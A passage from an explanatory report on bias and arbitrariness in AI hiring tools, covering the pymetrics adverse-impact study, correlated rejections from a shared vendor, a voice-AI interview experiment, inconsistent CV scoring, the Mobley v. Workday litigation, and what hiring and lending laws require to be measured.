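The finance model fails the four-fifths test badly, but the pooled figures pass. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, also uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how opposite patterns cancel out. In the real data, only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so the large gaps were probably masked more by hundreds of positions with small gaps than by opposite patterns cancelling out.

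The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a public employment system that covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. The audit found parity overall but disparities by salary, by age and among people with particular combinations of traits.

Adverse impact is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than a gap in a correspondence audit, where the applicants are identical. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well anyone would do the job, and an employer can defend a disparity in court by showing that the test is job-related. About 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race, which removed many positions from the analysis, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact. The result is hard to dismiss because pymetrics says it adjusts each model to avoid adverse impact before using it. A model balanced on one set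 of people can still produce a gap when different people apply.

### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant's rejections can also become linked. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all three reject a given applicant is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If all three run the same model on the same information, the chance is 40%, because anyone rejected by one employer is also rejected by the other two.

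The pymetrics results fall between these extremes. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but few applicants were scored by the same model twice. More often, they were scored by different models using the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions were much harder to get than others. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and still found that, for any number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

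Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the fictional applicants that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies. Total rejection was about as common in that data as it would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of total rejections in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

But Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, and real applicants aren't. Ten recruiters would reject someone with weak skills even if they all decided independently. Without a measure of applicants' quality, the study can't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

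A simulation gives some idea of whether these applicants could have avoided total rejection by applying more widely. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of them with 495 models, and every applicant got a "recommend" from at least 52. Few people can apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also restricted each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Recommended applicants would still have to be considered by a human recruiter.

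Bommasani and colleagues warn that employers using different vendors may still reject the same people if the vendors' products are built on the same underlying model, such as a language model. The pymetrics records can't be used to test this.

### Interviews by AI

A field experiment on AI interviews had more encouraging results. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions, which received 70,884 applications for 48 openings. All the openings were for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent, or a choice between the two. Their registered plan describes the technology as a large language model that holds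 natural conversations.

The agent asked the interview questions, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions after assessing every applicant's interview and score on a standard test. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants interviewed by the agent were, in relative terms, 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. Jabarian and Henkel think the agent drew out more useful information. Applicants who spoke to it gave clearer and more relevant answers. Of the applicants who could choose, 80% preferred the agent.

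The evidence on discrimination comes from a survey in which applicants interviewed by the agent reported gender discrimination half as often as those interviewed by a person. This difference matters to how people experience an interview, but applicants can report only the discrimination they notice. A woman who doesn't get an offer doesn't know whether a man with the same answers would have gotten one. An overall rise in offers also doesn't show whether men and women benefited equally.

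The result also depends on what the agent replaced. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), another field experiment, found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments that were absent from an AI's. Replacing a biased interviewer with an AI can make hiring fairer even if the AI isn't perfectly fair. However, the Philippine experiment supports using an agent only to gather information for a human, not to rank applicants.

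### Identical CVs, different scores

Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), it signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical vacancies for a technologist and ten for a legal officer. Ten invented candidates with identical CVs applied, one to each vacancy. In a second test, all ten applied to the same vacancy.

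Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection. Both also rated CVs higher when ChatGPT had written them from the job description, even though these CVs left out the names of employers and universities. The group could find little explanation of how either platform turned a CV into a score.

Talenteria (2026) replied that it couldn't comment conclusively without the test data and settings. It accepted that scores may vary as models, prompts and scoring methods change, and pointed out that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. But an employer who sees a number beside each name may not expect it to change when the CV is scored again.

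None of the candidates differed in race or gender, so the tests show arbitrary treatment, not bias against a group. They suggest that the instability Ul Haq and colleagues measured when they rescored unchanged CVs also occurs in products on sale. The preference for ChatGPT's CVs could harm a group if its members used such tools less, but Privacy International didn't test for that.

### Mobley v. Workday

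Applicants rarely learn enough about a screening tool to challenge it. In the main US attempt, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he met the requirements for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, applied for them, and was rejected every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs say this could have signalled his race.

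They also allege that Workday's AI may reproduce old biases because Workday trains it on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

A long run of rejections does not prove discrimination. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had those odds, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers by chance. The share would be higher if people differed in experience and in the jobs they chose.

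The central legal question was whether anyone could sue the vendor. US job discrimination laws apply to employers, and Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer hands over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it can be liable as the employer's agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of mechanically applying each employer's criteria, and that allegation was enough for the claim to go ahead.

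Lin showed why the theory was needed with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, since employers could otherwise avoid the law by automating.

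She rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, and she also rejected the claims that it intended to discriminate. The remaining theory was disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification.

The table gives the main rulings since then, most of which appear in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

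| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Older applicants may join the age claim as a group, for now |
| March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law covers job applicants |
| May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias-testing data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law and a disability claim may proceed |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal the age ruling before the case ends |

In the June ruling, Lin held that California law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly ran its screening from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs'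 factual allegations are true, so none of these rulings is a finding that Workday's tools discriminated.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer switches on and configures the AI features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also says applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

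That last comparison is of limited use because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. It would be more useful to know whether some groups were rejected or ignored more often where the feature was on, but the plaintiffs may not have the data to show this. According to Workday, their expert didn't analyse age because the records they obtained don't include it. The plaintiffs can't get Workday's own bias tests either. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the magistrate judge held the tests to be protected by attorney–client privilege because the company's lawyers had curated the data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

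The Stanford study needed a vendor's cooperation for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues got the records from pymetrics under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the results. They know of no way to obtain such data from other vendors, and they worry that their findings will discourage others from sharing it. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics. Even if they do, the study doesn't show what happened to Workday's applicants.

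### What the law requires anyone to measure

Few rules require anyone to count who gets the job or the loan.

| Rule | Who measures outcomes? | Would a test of the model's text be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, every year | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The provider tests the system, but no particular measure is fixed | Not clearly excluded, but hard to justify alone |
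| US disparate-impact law on hiring | Usually the plaintiff, after a dispute begins | No |
| US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Lenders report their decisions | No |

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the right test, because its auditors compare selection or scoring rates between groups, and a stereotype score can't replace either. But the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this kind of pooling hid adverse impact in the pymetrics data. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. Employers have some discretion over whether it covers them, and many publish nothing. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised the city's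 enforcement.

The EU AI Act classes systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias and test each system against measures suited to its purpose. A provider could include a stereotype test in its evidence, but these tests predict rankings poorly, so it would struggle to argue that one suits a product that ranks applicants. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit.

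Under American disparate-impact law, a plaintiff has to show that a practice excluded one group more than another, and what the system wrote about the group is at most supporting evidence. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, which has expressly included disparate impact since 1991, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it, though now without much federal help.

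Disparate-impact claims are less secure in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from Regulation B, which implements the Act. For home loans, plaintiffs can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Mortgage lenders must report each decision along with the applicant's race and sex, so outside researchers can look for gaps without the lender's permission, though the reports don't show what a language model contributed. Large US employers report only the make-up of their workforce, which leaves out rejected applicants.
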